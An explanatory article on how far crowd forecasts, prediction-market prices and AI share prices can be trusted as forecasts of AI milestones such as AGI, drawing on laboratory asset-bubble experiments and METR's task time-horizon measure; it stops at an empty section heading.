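# How Reliable Crowd and Market Forecasts of AI Timelines Are When Hype Drives Prices

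## What crowd and market forecasts of AI are

Forecasts of AI timelines are estimates of when AI systems will reach a stated milestone, such as proving a famous theorem or matching skilled professionals at every kind of desk work. People ask most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, though each forecasting project defines it differently. Crowd and market forecasts combine many people's opinions. They come from exchanges where people trade contracts for real money, sites where they trade with play money, platforms and expert panels that pool stated forecasts without trading, and stock markets, where investors' hopes for AI move the share prices of AI companies.

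### Contracts that pay a dollar

A dated contract pays $1 if a stated event happens before a stated date and nothing otherwise. Its resolution criteria are the written rules that determine whether it pays. One contract on the exchange Polymarket pays out if OpenAI or one of its official representatives announces by December 31, 2026 that the company has created an AGI. By June 2026 it had 504 traders and about $78,000 in trades, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket's markets.

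Traders, not the exchanges, set the prices on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi, and each trade matches two people who disagree. In Polymarket's example of a new market, one person offers 60 cents for "Yes" and another offers 40 cents for "No". The offers add up to a dollar, so the exchange takes the money and gives the first person a Yes share and the second a No share. Whoever turns out to be right collects the dollar.

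A contract's price can be read as a probability because it gives the buyer's break-even point. Someone who pays 40 cents for Yes gains 60 cents or loses 40, and over many such bets breaks even when the event happens 40% of the time. *Working with Event Contracts*, Kalshi's guide for new traders, gives the same arithmetic, in which a contract on an event with a 40% chance has an expected value of 40 cents. The probability read from a dated contract's price in this way is its implied probability.

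A real market price gives a slightly less exact probability than that. In early November 2026, traders on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* were betting on what Anthropic will be worth when it first sells shares to the public. For the range from $1.50 to $1.75 trillion, Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents. Because one Yes and one No together always pay out a dollar, an offer to sell No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to an offer to buy Yes at 62.7 cents. Polymarket displayed the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3, which is 65.5, as 66%. But a trader who thought the true chance was 64% or 67% had no profitable trade on either side, so the price narrowed the probability only to a range of about six points. When the gap between the best offers is wider than 10 cents, Polymarket shows the last traded price instead, which in a quiet market may come from a single old trade.

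Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket exchange billions of dollars a month, mostly on questions unrelated to AI. According to an essay in Asterisk (2026), sports accounted for roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections for over 80% of Polymarket's. There were dozens of AI markets, with $25 million in volume on which laboratory will have the top model on a given date. The essayist, a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company, thought these markets too poor in quality to inform decisions. For example, Kalshi's weekly "best AI" contracts cover too short a period, and they settle by Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes rather than objective tests.

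Manifold works in much the same way but uses play money. Its users can also write their own questions, which the real-money exchanges did not allow when Asterisk surveyed them. A Manifold price converts to a probability exactly as a Kalshi price does, but a trader who corrects an obviously wrong price earns no cash. It is unclear how much this affects accuracy. The Asterisk essayist wanted to compare the accuracy of real-money markets with that of Manifold and Metaculus but found too few questions in common.

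### Forecasts without trading

Metaculus users state probabilities and don't buy anything. The site publishes a community prediction, which is the median of users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. Metaculus says explicitly that it is not a prediction market. Users earn scores once the answer is known, and some tournaments pay cash prizes.

Taking the median makes it hard for a few enthusiasts to shift the result. If three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, the median is 60%, and it stays there even if the highest forecaster goes up to 99%. In a market, that person could keep buying and push the price up. But the median cannot remove a mood that most of the crowd shares. Metaculus acknowledges that individual biases balance out only if the whole group does not lean the same way.

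For a question about *when* something will happen, each user spreads probability over a range of dates, and the site reports the median date of the pooled result. In mid-2026 the median for the first general AI system on Metaculus was November 8, 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. This means the crowd gave an even chance that the system would arrive by that date, not that it expected the system to arrive that day. It also gave a one in four chance of arrival before March 26, 2028, and a one in four chance of a wait past October 2036, so the range stretches much further after the median than before it. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, someone who agreed with this crowd would value a contract that pays $1 if general AI arrives before November 8, 2030 at 50 cents, and one for arrival before March 26, 2028 at 25 cents. For a "weakly general" system, which has to meet a lower bar, the median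 was September 3, 2027.

Expert panels pool opinions in a similar way but choose whom to ask. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one such panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It has over 330 computer scientists, AI industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

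In that survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median year for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The 2050 date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Treating the two medians as one person's view, which is only roughly right, gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%). The chance would reach 50% some years later but before 2065, because the experts saw a 75% chance by that year on the same condition, or about 60% overall.

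The Metaculus and LEAP forecasts are about twenty years apart. The two groups answered different questions, so the gap can't all be attributed to excitement in one crowd or conservatism in the other. LEAP's question includes a cost limit and depends on the panel's own agreement.

### Fundamental value and bubbles

Share prices are the least direct of these forecasts, since a share is not tied to a particular event or date. An AI company's share price may rise because investors expect powerful AI soon, because they expect the company to take profits from its rivals, or because interest rates have fallen. Estimating a date for AGI from a share price therefore also requires a theory of how AI turns into profit.

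Economists' standard way to judge whether a share price makes sense starts from fundamental value. This is what an asset is worth based on its expected payouts, ignoring what the owner might get by reselling it. For a share, that means adding up all expected future payouts, with less weight on later ones because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. From here on, "bubble" means heavy trading at prices well above fundamental value, usually followed by a crash. A buyer in a bubble may know that an asset is worth $20 and still pay $50, expecting to find someone who will pay $60.

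Researchers define "bubble" in different ways. In *What are Asset Price Bubbles?*, Baumann and Janischewski (2025) sorted 122 papers by their definitions. Most of the papers define a bubble as a departure from fundamental value, but some consider only whether the price climbs for a long time and then collapses. If a company's prospects improved and then worsened, its shares could climb and collapse without departing from fundamental value, so only the second definition would count this as a bubble. Baumann and Janischewski also point out that a price above fundamental value does not have to fall at any particular time.

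Some economists doubt that the idea of a bubble is useful at all. Baumann and Janischewski quote Eugene Fama, the economist most closely tied to the view that market prices already reflect all public information, who complained that the word "drives me nuts". People speak of the internet bubble, he said, but most people at the time expected the internet to revolutionize business, and companies with a head start looked likely to do very well. Holders of AI shares could make the same argument today. Robert Shiller, who has argued the other side, suspected that the disagreement came partly from the lack of an agreed definition.

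On October 10, 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that "the AI bubble bursts" by the end of the year at 6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). Because "AI bubble" has no agreed definition, whoever writes the contract has to specify what counts as bursting, for example a fall of a given size in a given share index. The 6% is a forecast of whatever the contract's rules describe, so a trader could buy No while believing that AI shares cost far too much.

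Fundamental value is simpler for a dated contract than for a share, because the contract has a single possible payout of $1 rather than an endless stream of payouts to estimate. Its fundamental value is the true chance of the event times $1, or a little less for distant dates because the money comes late. If the true chance that some AI milestone arrives before 2028 is 20%, the contract is worth 20 cents. If it trades at 45 cents, the extra 25 cents reflect something other than the evidence, perhaps buyers' hope of selling at 55 next week. Unlike a share, the contract cannot stay overpriced forever, because after the deadline it is worth either $1 or nothing.

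Nobody can observe the 20%. The "true chance" here means the chance given all the evidence available at the time, and people weigh that evidence differently. The outcome does not reveal the true chance either. If the milestone arrives, the contract pays $1, but that could have happened whether the chance was 20% or 45%.

Observers can measure a forecasting site's calibration, the match between its stated chances and how often the events happen. If a site gives 70% to a hundred events and about seventy of them occur, its forecasts at that level are well calibrated. But measuring calibration requires many finished questions, and AGI will arrive at most once. A good record on elections or inflation is some evidence that a site's AGI forecast is reliable, but it is weaker evidence than a good record on AGI, which nobody has.

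### The dispute over hype

Defenders of markets hold that traders correct hype because errors are profitable to fix. Suppose enthusiasm has pushed a contract to 60 cents when the true chance is 40%. A No contract then costs 40 cents and is worth 60 cents on average, so a doubter gains about 20 cents per contract on average, and the price falls as doubters buy. Kalshi concludes that its prices should match the true probabilities. Friedrich Hayek made a related argument in 1945, that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people. In 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars said in a joint statement that prediction markets could improve public and private decisions. The argument depends on the doubters being right and trading with enough money to move the price. On Kalshi they must also pay the full price of their position in advance, and that money is tied up until the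 question closes unless they sell early.

Others think hype pulls AI prices away from the evidence. One example is from late November 2026, just after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician working with the AI model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for some 150 years. Within about a week, the price of a Kalshi contract on whether P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, called the jump "an overreaction". He also thought the old price had been too low, and that the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were still too low after the jump. On his reading, the same news left some contracts on the question priced too high and others too low, which doesn't fit the view that hype simply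 pushes prices up.

The same proof is the best recent evidence for people who say that crowds have expected AI progress to be too slow. Just before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was about 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz said this comparison was slightly unfair to the forecasters, since many do not update their forecasts, and guessed that they really expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035 but nowhere near 2026. Some of the error may also reflect private information, since in the last weeks Alpöge knew how far the work had come and the crowd did not. That could explain why the forecast was still far off in November, but it explains less of the error in July. A single theorem is also a small sample, and the wider record of AI forecasts includes misses in both directions.

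A crowd can be slow for years and then overshoot in a week, so these positions conflict less than they seem to. The checks below test them, starting with laboratory markets, where the experimenter sets the payouts and the fundamental value is known.

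## How bubbles form in laboratory markets where the true value is known

Most laboratory studies of bubbles copy the design in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988).

### The standard market

Each trader starts with some cash and some shares in an invented asset. Trading runs for 15 periods of a few minutes each, and each share pays a dividend at the end of every period. The experimenter draws the dividend at random from a list of amounts and probabilities that all the traders know. *Nonspeculative Bubbles Revisited* (Tucker and Xu, 2024) uses dividends of 0, 8, 28 or 60 units of laboratory money with equal probability, for an average of 24. Shares are worthless after the fifteenth dividend. Traders take home real money based on their starting cash, dividends and trading gains or losses.

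Participants trade by double auction, much as on a stock exchange. Anyone can post an offer to buy or sell, and a trade happens when someone accepts one.

Dividends are the only thing a share ever pays, so its fundamental value is the average dividend times the number of dividends still to come:

fundamental value in period t = average dividend × (15 − t + 1)

With an average dividend of 24 cents, a share is worth 15 × $0.24 = $3.60 in period 1, $1.92 in period 8, when eight dividends are left, and $0.24 in period 15. Porter and Smith report in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, a review of 72 such markets first published in 1994, that the experimenters calculated this value and told every trader before each period.

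Standard theory implies that these shares should trade close to their value. Nobody should pay much more than 24 cents in period 15, because only one dividend remains. A buyer in period 14 can therefore expect one dividend and a resale price of about 24 cents, which makes the share worth 48 cents. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to period 1.

But with inexperienced traders, prices usually open low and then climb to two or three times fundamental value. If the peak came in period 8, the price would be $3.84 to $5.76, which is more than the share was worth when all fifteen dividends were still to come. The boom lasts around ten periods, during which the average share changes hands five or six times. In nearly all cases the price has crashed to fundamental value by period 15. In the original experiments, 14 of 22 markets had a bubble, and bubbles were less common when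 traders had experience of such markets.

Similar bubbles occasionally form outside the laboratory in assets whose value is public. Porter and Smith cite the Spain Fund, an investment fund whose shares trade on an exchange like those of a company. Investors could compare the share price with the market value of the fund's holdings. In mid-1989 the shares sold for less than the holdings were worth. By week 15 they sold at a premium of 250%, and by week 61 they were back at a discount.

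### Two measures of mispricing

Two numbers now serve as common measures of how far a laboratory price strays. Relative deviation (RD) is the average gap between price and value, divided by the average value. Relative absolute deviation (RAD) is the same except that every gap counts as positive, whether the price was too high or too low:

RD = average of (price − value) ÷ average value

RAD = average of |price − value| ÷ average value

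Take a three-period market with an average dividend of 24 cents and some invented prices:

| Period | Value | Price | Price − value | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 60 | −12 | 12 |
| 2 | 48 | 84 | +36 | 36 |
| 3 | 24 | 36 | +12 | 12 |
| Average | 48 | 60 | +12 | 20 |

Here RD is 12 ÷ 48 = 0.25, so the asset was overpriced by a quarter on average. RAD is larger, at 20 ÷ 48 or about 0.42, because it adds the underpricing in period 1 to the later overpricing, whereas RD subtracts it. If the underpricing and overpricing were equal, RD would be zero and only RAD would show the errors.

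Tucker and Xu ran five ordinary markets in New Zealand, with eight traders in most of their sessions. The median RD was 0.70 and the median RAD was 0.80. A share was worth an average of 192 units over the 15 periods, so an RD of 0.70 means that buyers paid about 134 units too much on average.

### Hope of resale

The oldest explanation is that traders knowingly overpay because they hope to resell at a higher price. Smith and colleagues suspected that this happens because traders lack common knowledge of rationality. Each trader may be rational but doubt that the others are, or doubt that the others trust one another to be rational.

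A little doubt about whether other traders will act sensibly is enough to break the backward argument. Suppose a trader in period 14 thinks somebody will foolishly pay 80 cents in period 15 for a share worth 24. Buying now brings an average dividend of 24 cents plus 80 cents from the sale, so any price below $1.04 looks profitable, even though the share is worth only 48 cents. If several traders think this way, the price goes well above 48 cents, although none of them has made an arithmetic mistake.

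Porter and Smith also concluded, largely by ruling out alternatives, that bubbles come from uncertainty about how other people will behave. When they made the dividend fixed and known, bubbles were about as large and lasted longer, 11 periods on average instead of about 9. They also tested whether bubbles start because people with too many shares or too much cash trade early to get a better mix, which could keep opening prices low and start a trend as prices recover. Giving everyone the same starting portfolio made no significant difference.

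The most direct test was a futures market, in which traders could agree during the first periods on a price for a share in period 8. The futures price showed everyone what price the group expected halfway through. Bubbles became smaller but did not disappear, roughly as expected if doubt about other traders is a large part of the cause and the futures price removes only some of it. However, these tests used few markets. Four had equal portfolios, and only three inexperienced groups traded with fixed dividends and three with futures.

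### Bubbles without resale

Lei, Noussair and Plott tested the resale explanation in 2001 by making resale impossible. Some participants could only buy shares, and the others could only sell them. A buyer could gain from a share only by collecting its dividends, so no buyer had a reason to pay extra in the hope of a higher price later. Bubbles still appeared, and the experimenters concluded that traders' own mistakes could produce a bubble without speculation.

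Lei, Noussair and Plott had run only three markets without resale, and their treatments also differed in dividends and in how much cash the traders held. Tucker and Xu repeated the experiment with nine markets, keeping dividends and starting cash the same throughout. The median relative absolute deviation (RAD), which measures how far prices are from true value, was 0.96 without resale and 0.80 in the ordinary markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Prices were about three times as volatile without resale.

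When buyers couldn't resell, shares often sold for more than the highest total they could possibly pay in dividends, a stricter benchmark than fundamental value. With a top dividend of 60, a share in period 7 has nine dividends left and can pay at most 540. From that period on, the average price was above the maximum. Buyers paid more than the maximum in 44% of all purchases. Because they couldn't resell, they were certain to lose money on these trades, so hope of resale cannot explain them.

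Bubbles may instead form because some traders don't grasp that the share loses value every period, even when the experimenter announces its value. Other experimenters found no bubble when they described the asset as stock in a gold mine that runs out, which supports this explanation.

Tucker and Xu nonetheless doubt that the ban on resale isolates confusion, because a shortage of shares alone could have pushed prices up. Buyers in these markets begin with cash and no shares, and they can only buy. They bought 44% of all the shares in the first period, paying an average of 631 units for a share worth 360. Every purchase also permanently removes a share from the market. On average, three of the four sellers had sold everything by the end, while buyers still held about ten times the price of a share in cash.

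This objection is a good reason not to draw conclusions about ordinary markets. It is a weaker defense of the buyers who paid more than the maximum. Whatever prompted them, they made a mistake, because a shortage of shares that are sure to lose money is no reason to buy them.

The better evidence on ordinary markets comes from an earlier experiment by Tucker and Xu in 2023. They allowed resale but taxed away all profits from it, and the bubbles almost disappeared. If confusion alone caused bubbles, confused traders would still have overpaid under the tax. The most likely reading of the two experiments together is that confusion can produce a bubble in an unusual market, but the prospect of a resale profit causes much of the bubble in the standard market.

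Lei, Noussair and Plott also suggested that people in an experiment may trade because they have nothing else to do. They tested this by opening a second market in an ordinary good, and Tucker and Xu repeated that test too. With the second market open, trades per share fell from 4.18 to 1.78, but the overpricing hardly changed. Boredom therefore seems to explain some of the trading in these experiments but little of the mispricing. Lei, Noussair and Plott had suspected that a second market combined with a ban on resale would reduce bubbles, because two of their three markets of that type had none. In Tucker and Xu's nine such markets, the median RAD was 2.10, well over twice the figure for ordinary markets.

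### Too much cash

Bubbles are also larger when traders have more money relative to the shares for sale. The usual measure is the cash-to-asset ratio, the total cash in the market divided by the total fundamental value of the shares. Each trader in Tucker and Xu's ordinary markets started with 10,000 units of cash and ten shares worth 360 each, a ratio of 2.78. Caginalp, Porter and Smith estimated in 2001 that each extra dollar of cash per share raises the peak price by about a dollar. Tucker and Xu cite several later experiments that also found worse mispricing with more cash.

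The ratio of cash to share value rises during a session even if traders receive no more money. By period 15 the ten shares are worth 24 each, so the same 10,000 units of cash give a ratio of 41.67. Traders therefore still have enough cash to pay high prices long after the value has fallen.

Cash can explain how high prices last, but not why traders want to pay them. Mispricing also doesn't follow the cash-to-asset ratio closely in every experiment. In Tucker and Xu's markets without resale, the ratio ended more than four times as high as in their other markets, yet the median RAD was not significantly higher than in the ordinary ones. Cash seems more like a condition that lets the other causes operate. In Lei, Noussair and Plott's experiments, the ratio varied from 1 in some sessions to nearly 28 in others.

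### Forecasts that follow the price

Smith and colleagues asked traders to predict the next period's average price and paid a prize to the best forecaster. Porter and Smith report that from early on, traders expected prices to rise, although they knew that the value was falling. The traders projected the recent past forward, so their average forecast missed every jump and turning point and reflected each one only a period later.

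A simple count of orders often anticipated turning points that the traders' own forecasts missed. Smith and colleagues compared each period's price change with the number of bids to buy minus the number of offers to sell in the previous period. When bids and offers are equal, the price should fall by about one average dividend, or 24 cents, because each share has one less dividend left to pay. When bids outnumber offers, the price should fall less or rise. The rule was still far from precise, accounting for between 4% and 63% of the variation in price changes, depending on the market.

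Learning-to-forecast experiments isolate the role of predictions. Participants do not trade at all. They predict the price, a computer turns their predictions into a market price, and they earn money for accuracy. Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz (2017), in *Bubble formation and (in)efficient markets in learning-to-forecast and optimise experiments*, used groups of six people over 50 rounds. The asset paid a constant dividend of 3.3 and the interest rate was 5%, so its fundamental value was 3.3 ÷ 0.05 = 66 in every round. This removes the falling value that may confuse people in the 1988 design. Apart from a small random term, the price in each round was:

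price = 66 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 66)

In this market, the price ends up close to the forecast most people share, even when that forecast is far from the fundamental value. If all six people predict 80, the price is 79.3 and everyone earns almost the full reward. If one of them works out that the fundamental value is 66 and predicts that while the other five stay at 80, the average forecast is 77.7 and the price is about 77.1. The five are off by about 3 and each earn roughly 1,080 of a possible 1,300, while the person who knew the true value is off by 11 and earns nothing.

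The same experiment compared groups that only made forecasts, groups that only chose how much to buy or sell, and groups that did both. The price did not reliably settle at 66 in any type of group. With forecasts alone, it was relatively stable and drifted upward. When people both forecast and traded, it boomed and crashed repeatedly, sometimes reaching more than three times the asset's true value. Participants in these groups based their forecasts almost entirely on the last price, and most did not trade the quantity that was best given their own forecasts. Poor forecasts and poor trading both contributed to the bubbles, which were worst when the two were combined.

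Price growth can also speed up as a bubble develops. Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes (2012), in *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments*, analyzed an earlier forecasting experiment in which the fundamental value was 60. In the three groups they studied closely, the growth rate rose as the price moved further from 60, at least late in the bubble. The price level predicted this acceleration better than recent percentage gains did, so participants seem to have started from the high price when making their next forecast.

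### How well the findings hold up

Bubbles in the 1988 design are well established. *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* covers 33 published articles and 25 working papers, with close to 1,600 bubble measurements. The evidence on which kinds of traders produce them is much weaker.

Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, retested 17 claims from four prominent studies. They preregistered their plans before running 166 new markets with 1,544 participants. The original researchers had reported 14 of the 17 results as statistically significant. Only 3 of those 14 held up, and the average effect was 2.9% of its original size.

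Much of what failed to replicate concerned traders' moods and character. Earlier experiments had suggested that emotions or weak self-control drive mispricing, but both effects were indistinguishable from zero in the new markets, according to *Unleashing Animal Spirits*, a page in FORRT's online atlas of replications. A reported link between having more women in a market and smaller bubbles also failed to replicate, according to FORRT's *Thar SHE Blows?*.

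Two kinds of finding held up when retested. FORRT's *What Makes a Good Trader?* reports that traders still earned more if they scored well on cognitive reflection (the habit of checking a tempting first answer), fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) or theory of mind (reading other people's intentions). But the new markets gave no support to any of six claims about how such traits combine. FORRT's *Thar She Blows* also reports much less mispricing when people were experienced, having already traded in one market. The results on skill are about who makes money, and a skilled trader can profit from a bubble without doing anything to stop it.

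The failed result on emotions matters most for anyone who thinks of hype as contagious excitement. Gotsman, Noussair and Qu tested the same question by showing people virtual-reality videos that changed their mood before they traded. The videos did not move market prices, but market activity strongly affected how people felt afterward. On this evidence, excitement around a rising price may be mostly a result of the rise. Hype can still move prices without changing people's moods, by changing what they expect others to pay.

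Huber and colleagues did not settle the dispute over resale, cash and extrapolation as explanations for bubbles. The evidence for those explanations still comes from smaller experiments, often with fewer than ten markets per treatment. Several separate experiments support the effect of cash, and a larger repeat experiment also found bubbles without resale, though what that result means is disputed. There is less evidence from futures markets.

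### What differs for AI forecasts

Traders in the 1988 design all have the same information and are told the correct value before every period. For a contract on AGI nobody knows that value, so the measures RD and RAD, which need it as an input, have no direct use. It is less clear that not knowing the value makes bubbles worse. Making dividends certain did not shrink bubbles in Porter and Smith's markets. In *Bubbles, Crashes and Endogenous Uncertainty in Linked Asset and Product Markets*, dividends came from the profits of a firm that a participant ran in some sessions, so traders could not be sure of them. The usual bubbles appeared. But the date of AGI is more deeply uncertain than the profits of a small invented firm, because people disagree about which evidence is relevant.

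An AI market also has to combine information held by different people, which the 1988 bubble design leaves out. Experiments on this are less encouraging than Hayek's argument would suggest. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* reports a largely failed attempt to replicate a classic 1988 experiment by Plott and Sunder, in which prices had seemed to pool what traders separately knew. The market did pool the information under a different combination of features, but the paper concludes that such pooling is fragile and should be expected only in limited circumstances.

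Hope of resale can also inflate the price of a dated contract, but never past $1. That cap is weak protection for long shots, such as a contract on an AI breakthrough within months. A contract on an event with a 60% chance can cost at most 1.7 times its value, but one on an event with a 5% chance can cost up to 20 times its value. The forecasting experiment that Hüsler and colleagues analyzed had a similar ceiling. Participants could not predict a price above 1,000 for an asset worth 60, which is proportionally the same limit as for a contract with a true chance of 6%. They knew about the limit, and Hüsler and colleagues expected them to become cautious well before reaching it, but they did not.

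Like laboratory shares, dated contracts tend to lose value as time passes. Suppose a milestone has a constant 2% chance of arriving each month. A contract that pays $1 if it arrives within a year is worth about 21 cents, and if nothing happens for six months, the contract is worth about 11 cents. Traders who start from last month's price, as people did in the experiments, would leave the contract overpriced even without any new enthusiasm about AI. But news about AI progress can raise the monthly chance, so a price that stays level does not prove an error.

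The comparison with laboratory markets is even weaker for forecasts made without trading. In the learning-to-forecast experiments, people were paid for predicting a price that their own predictions determined. Metaculus scores depend on the event itself, and a crowd that expects AGI in 2030 does not make it happen by expecting it. Someone who is right while everyone else is wrong eventually gets the better score. Users can still copy the community's number or extend a recent trend, but they are not rewarded for agreeing with the crowd. AI share prices are closer to the experiments, because an investor who plans to sell next year depends on what other investors will pay then.

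## Checking whether anything ties the price to a real value

Announcing the fundamental value before every period did not stop bubbles in the 1988 design. Later experimenters tried other ways to focus traders on that value. Some worked well, but the experimenters disagree about why. The reason matters for AI forecasts, where nobody can announce the value.

### Making the value plain

In *Thar she bursts*, Kirchler, Huber and Stöckl (2012) tested whether confusion about a share's falling value causes bubbles. They ran markets of ten traders over ten periods. In some markets, the share paid 0 or 10 each period with equal chance, so its value started at 50 and fell by 5 a period. In others, it paid 5 or cost its owner 5 with equal chance, for an average of zero, and the experimenters bought back every share for 50 at the end, so its value stayed at 50. They also varied whether traders' cash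 grew relative to the value of the shares.

When the asset's real value stayed constant, bubbles almost disappeared, whether or not cash was growing. When the value fell, prices strayed from it, but they were too high overall only if cash was also growing. According to a questionnaire, many traders wrongly believed the falling value would stay constant. The gold-mine description mentioned earlier, which comes from the same experiment, reduced both mispricing and overpricing even though the value still fell.

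Baghestanian and Walker, in *Thar She Blows Again* (2014), suspected instead that the trading screen was keeping prices near the true value. In the constant-value markets, the price chart for the first period started at 50, the true value, and jumped back to 50 after every new offer. They ran six markets with this feature and six without it. With it, the average gap between price and value (the RAD) was about 5% or less in every market. Without it, two markets had large bubbles, with RADs of 81% and 92%, while the other four stayed fairly close to the value, with RADs of 3% to 12%. They concluded that a cue in the first period alone is enough to prevent or greatly reduce bubbles. Their data support that for an asset with a constant value, but are weaker evidence that removing the cue brings bubbles back, since most markets without it had no large bubble and the difference in RAD over the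 whole session was significant only at the 10% level.

They then started the chart at numbers unrelated to the share's value, using 90 in five markets and 10 in another five. Everyone could eventually sell the share back for 50. When the chart started at 90, the average first-period price was 87.4. Prices came down slowly in four of these markets, and the fifth had a pronounced bubble. When the chart started at 10, four of the five markets opened below 50, climbed past it and then fell back.

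Better understanding can't be the whole explanation if the meaningless number 90 moves prices almost as far. Baghestanian and Walker also reexamined the individual trades from the 2012 experiment. If the simpler designs had eliminated confusion, more people should have bought below the true value and sold above it. About 21% of traders mostly did so in the standard market and 23% to 28% in the others, a difference too small to be statistically significant. With only 60 traders per design, the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement, so confusion may still be part of the explanation.

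A steady price is therefore weak evidence that the price is well informed. A forecast for AGI that has stayed near the same year for months may reflect careful judgment or just the first number people saw. In the laboratory, the final payment of 50 eventually corrected wrong prices. An AI forecast that is not expected to settle soon has nothing comparable to correct a bad starting number.

### Traders who never collect the payout

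Hirota and Sunder, in *Price Bubbles sans Dividend Anchors* (2007), tested what happens when investors have no stake in the final payout. In some sessions, investors held their shares to maturity and collected the dividends, and prices converged on the value those dividends implied. In others, investors left the market early and received the price at that point instead of the dividends. Prices in those sessions lost their connection to the dividends and could settle at any level. The investors who left early tended to predict future prices from current ones instead of reasoning backward from the final payout.

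How long a person plans to hold an asset thus matters as much as whether the asset has a definite payout. Someone who buys a contract on AGI arriving before 2035 and expects to sell it next month resembles Hirota and Sunder's second group, even though the contract will eventually pay $1 or nothing. A buyer who plans to hold it until 2035 has to consider how likely AGI is to arrive by then.

### Announcements about the price

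In AI markets, people with varying knowledge constantly say that prices are too high or too low. In *The Effect of Reliability, Content and Timing of Public Announcements*, Corgnet, Kujal and Porter (2010) added such statements to the 1988 design. In each market, nine traders saw the message "The price is too high" or "The price is too low" on their screens in periods 3, 7 and 12. In some markets, the experimenters chose the message by rolling a die in front of the traders. In others, they picked it in advance without saying how. In a third set, the message was always true because they based it on whether the previous period's price had been above or below the fundamental value. Traders knew which procedure applied.

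Among new traders, messages chosen by a die roll had no significant effect. A preselected "too high" message worked best, with the price climbing relative to value for 5.7 periods on average, compared with 10.3 in markets with no message. With the always-true message, the price climbed for 8.3 periods, and the effect was only marginally significant on two of the measures. A preselected "too low" message had little effect.

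The true message did worse than the preselected one because of its content and timing. New traders' prices usually start below fundamental value, so in all three groups of new traders the true message was "too low" in periods 3 and 7, and a correct message that the price is too low doesn't protect against a later bubble. The message switched to "too high" only in period 12, when most of the bubble had already happened.

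The same traders then took part in a second market. Bubbles normally shrink the second time, but they did not shrink much when the message was "too low", even when traders had watched a die choose it. Corgnet and colleagues think that people used messages mainly to confirm what they already believed. In separate sessions, an average of 73% of new traders said the price was too high, compared with 53% of experienced traders, which may explain why traders were more receptive to "too low" the second time. But each treatment had only three groups, so the comparison between treatments is suggestive at best.

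### What to ask of an AI forecast

These experiments suggest checking whether an AI question settles on something outsiders can measure, how soon it settles, and whether evidence about the outcome arrives before then. Interim evidence matters because a dated contract, unlike a share in a laboratory market, pays no dividends before it settles.

Prices can respond sensibly to evidence about an asset's value. In *Reaction to public information in markets*, Corgnet, Kujal and Porter (2013) released information about an asset's dividend in steps, and price changes were consistent with the news. This held for inexperienced traders too, and however unsure traders were of the odds. That is encouraging for forecasting AI, where nobody knows the odds, although a dividend announcement in an experiment is much easier to interpret than a new AI model.

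Early settlement may also help. The single futures market described earlier made bubbles smaller, and Noussair and Tucker (2006) seem to have eliminated them with a futures market for each of the fifteen periods. The nearest equivalent for AI is a series of questions that settle year by year, so that traders learn from the early answers before the later questions settle.

### METR's time horizon as an early signal

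One of the most closely followed signals of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 80%.

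In May 2026, METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The model should therefore succeed on about four in five software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. The three hours are the person's working time, and the model may finish much faster.

The measure does well on the check because it is published, it gets new readings as new models come out, and a question about it can settle within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute has used it to ask its LEAP panel when a model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks of eight hours or more. A panelist who expects this in 2028 can learn a lot by the end of 2027 about whether that forecast is on track.

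But the measure rises in jumps. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the LEAP survey opened on April 20, 2026. Less than three weeks later, the Mythos result doubled it, to roughly the level the panel had expected for the end of the year. The measure stays flat between such results, and both the flat periods and the jumps partly reflect when METR gets to test a model.

The number also depends on the success rate. The same model has a longer horizon at 50% than at 80%, so a headline that compares one model's 50% figure with another's 80% figure may show progress that doesn't exist. The estimate also becomes less certain as models improve, because only long tasks can distinguish a model that succeeds on nearly all the short ones from a better model, and long tasks are expensive to build and to time people on.

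The largest weakness is that the tasks differ from the work people care about. METR needs tasks that a person can start from written instructions and that someone can mark as done or not done. Much professional work has unclear goals and depends on colleagues and months of context. The measure also counts human hours, so it does not show whether a model does the work at a reasonable cost. A long time horizon is good evidence about a model's ability in software and weaker evidence about its ability in law, management or nursing.

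### Three ways to settle an AGI question

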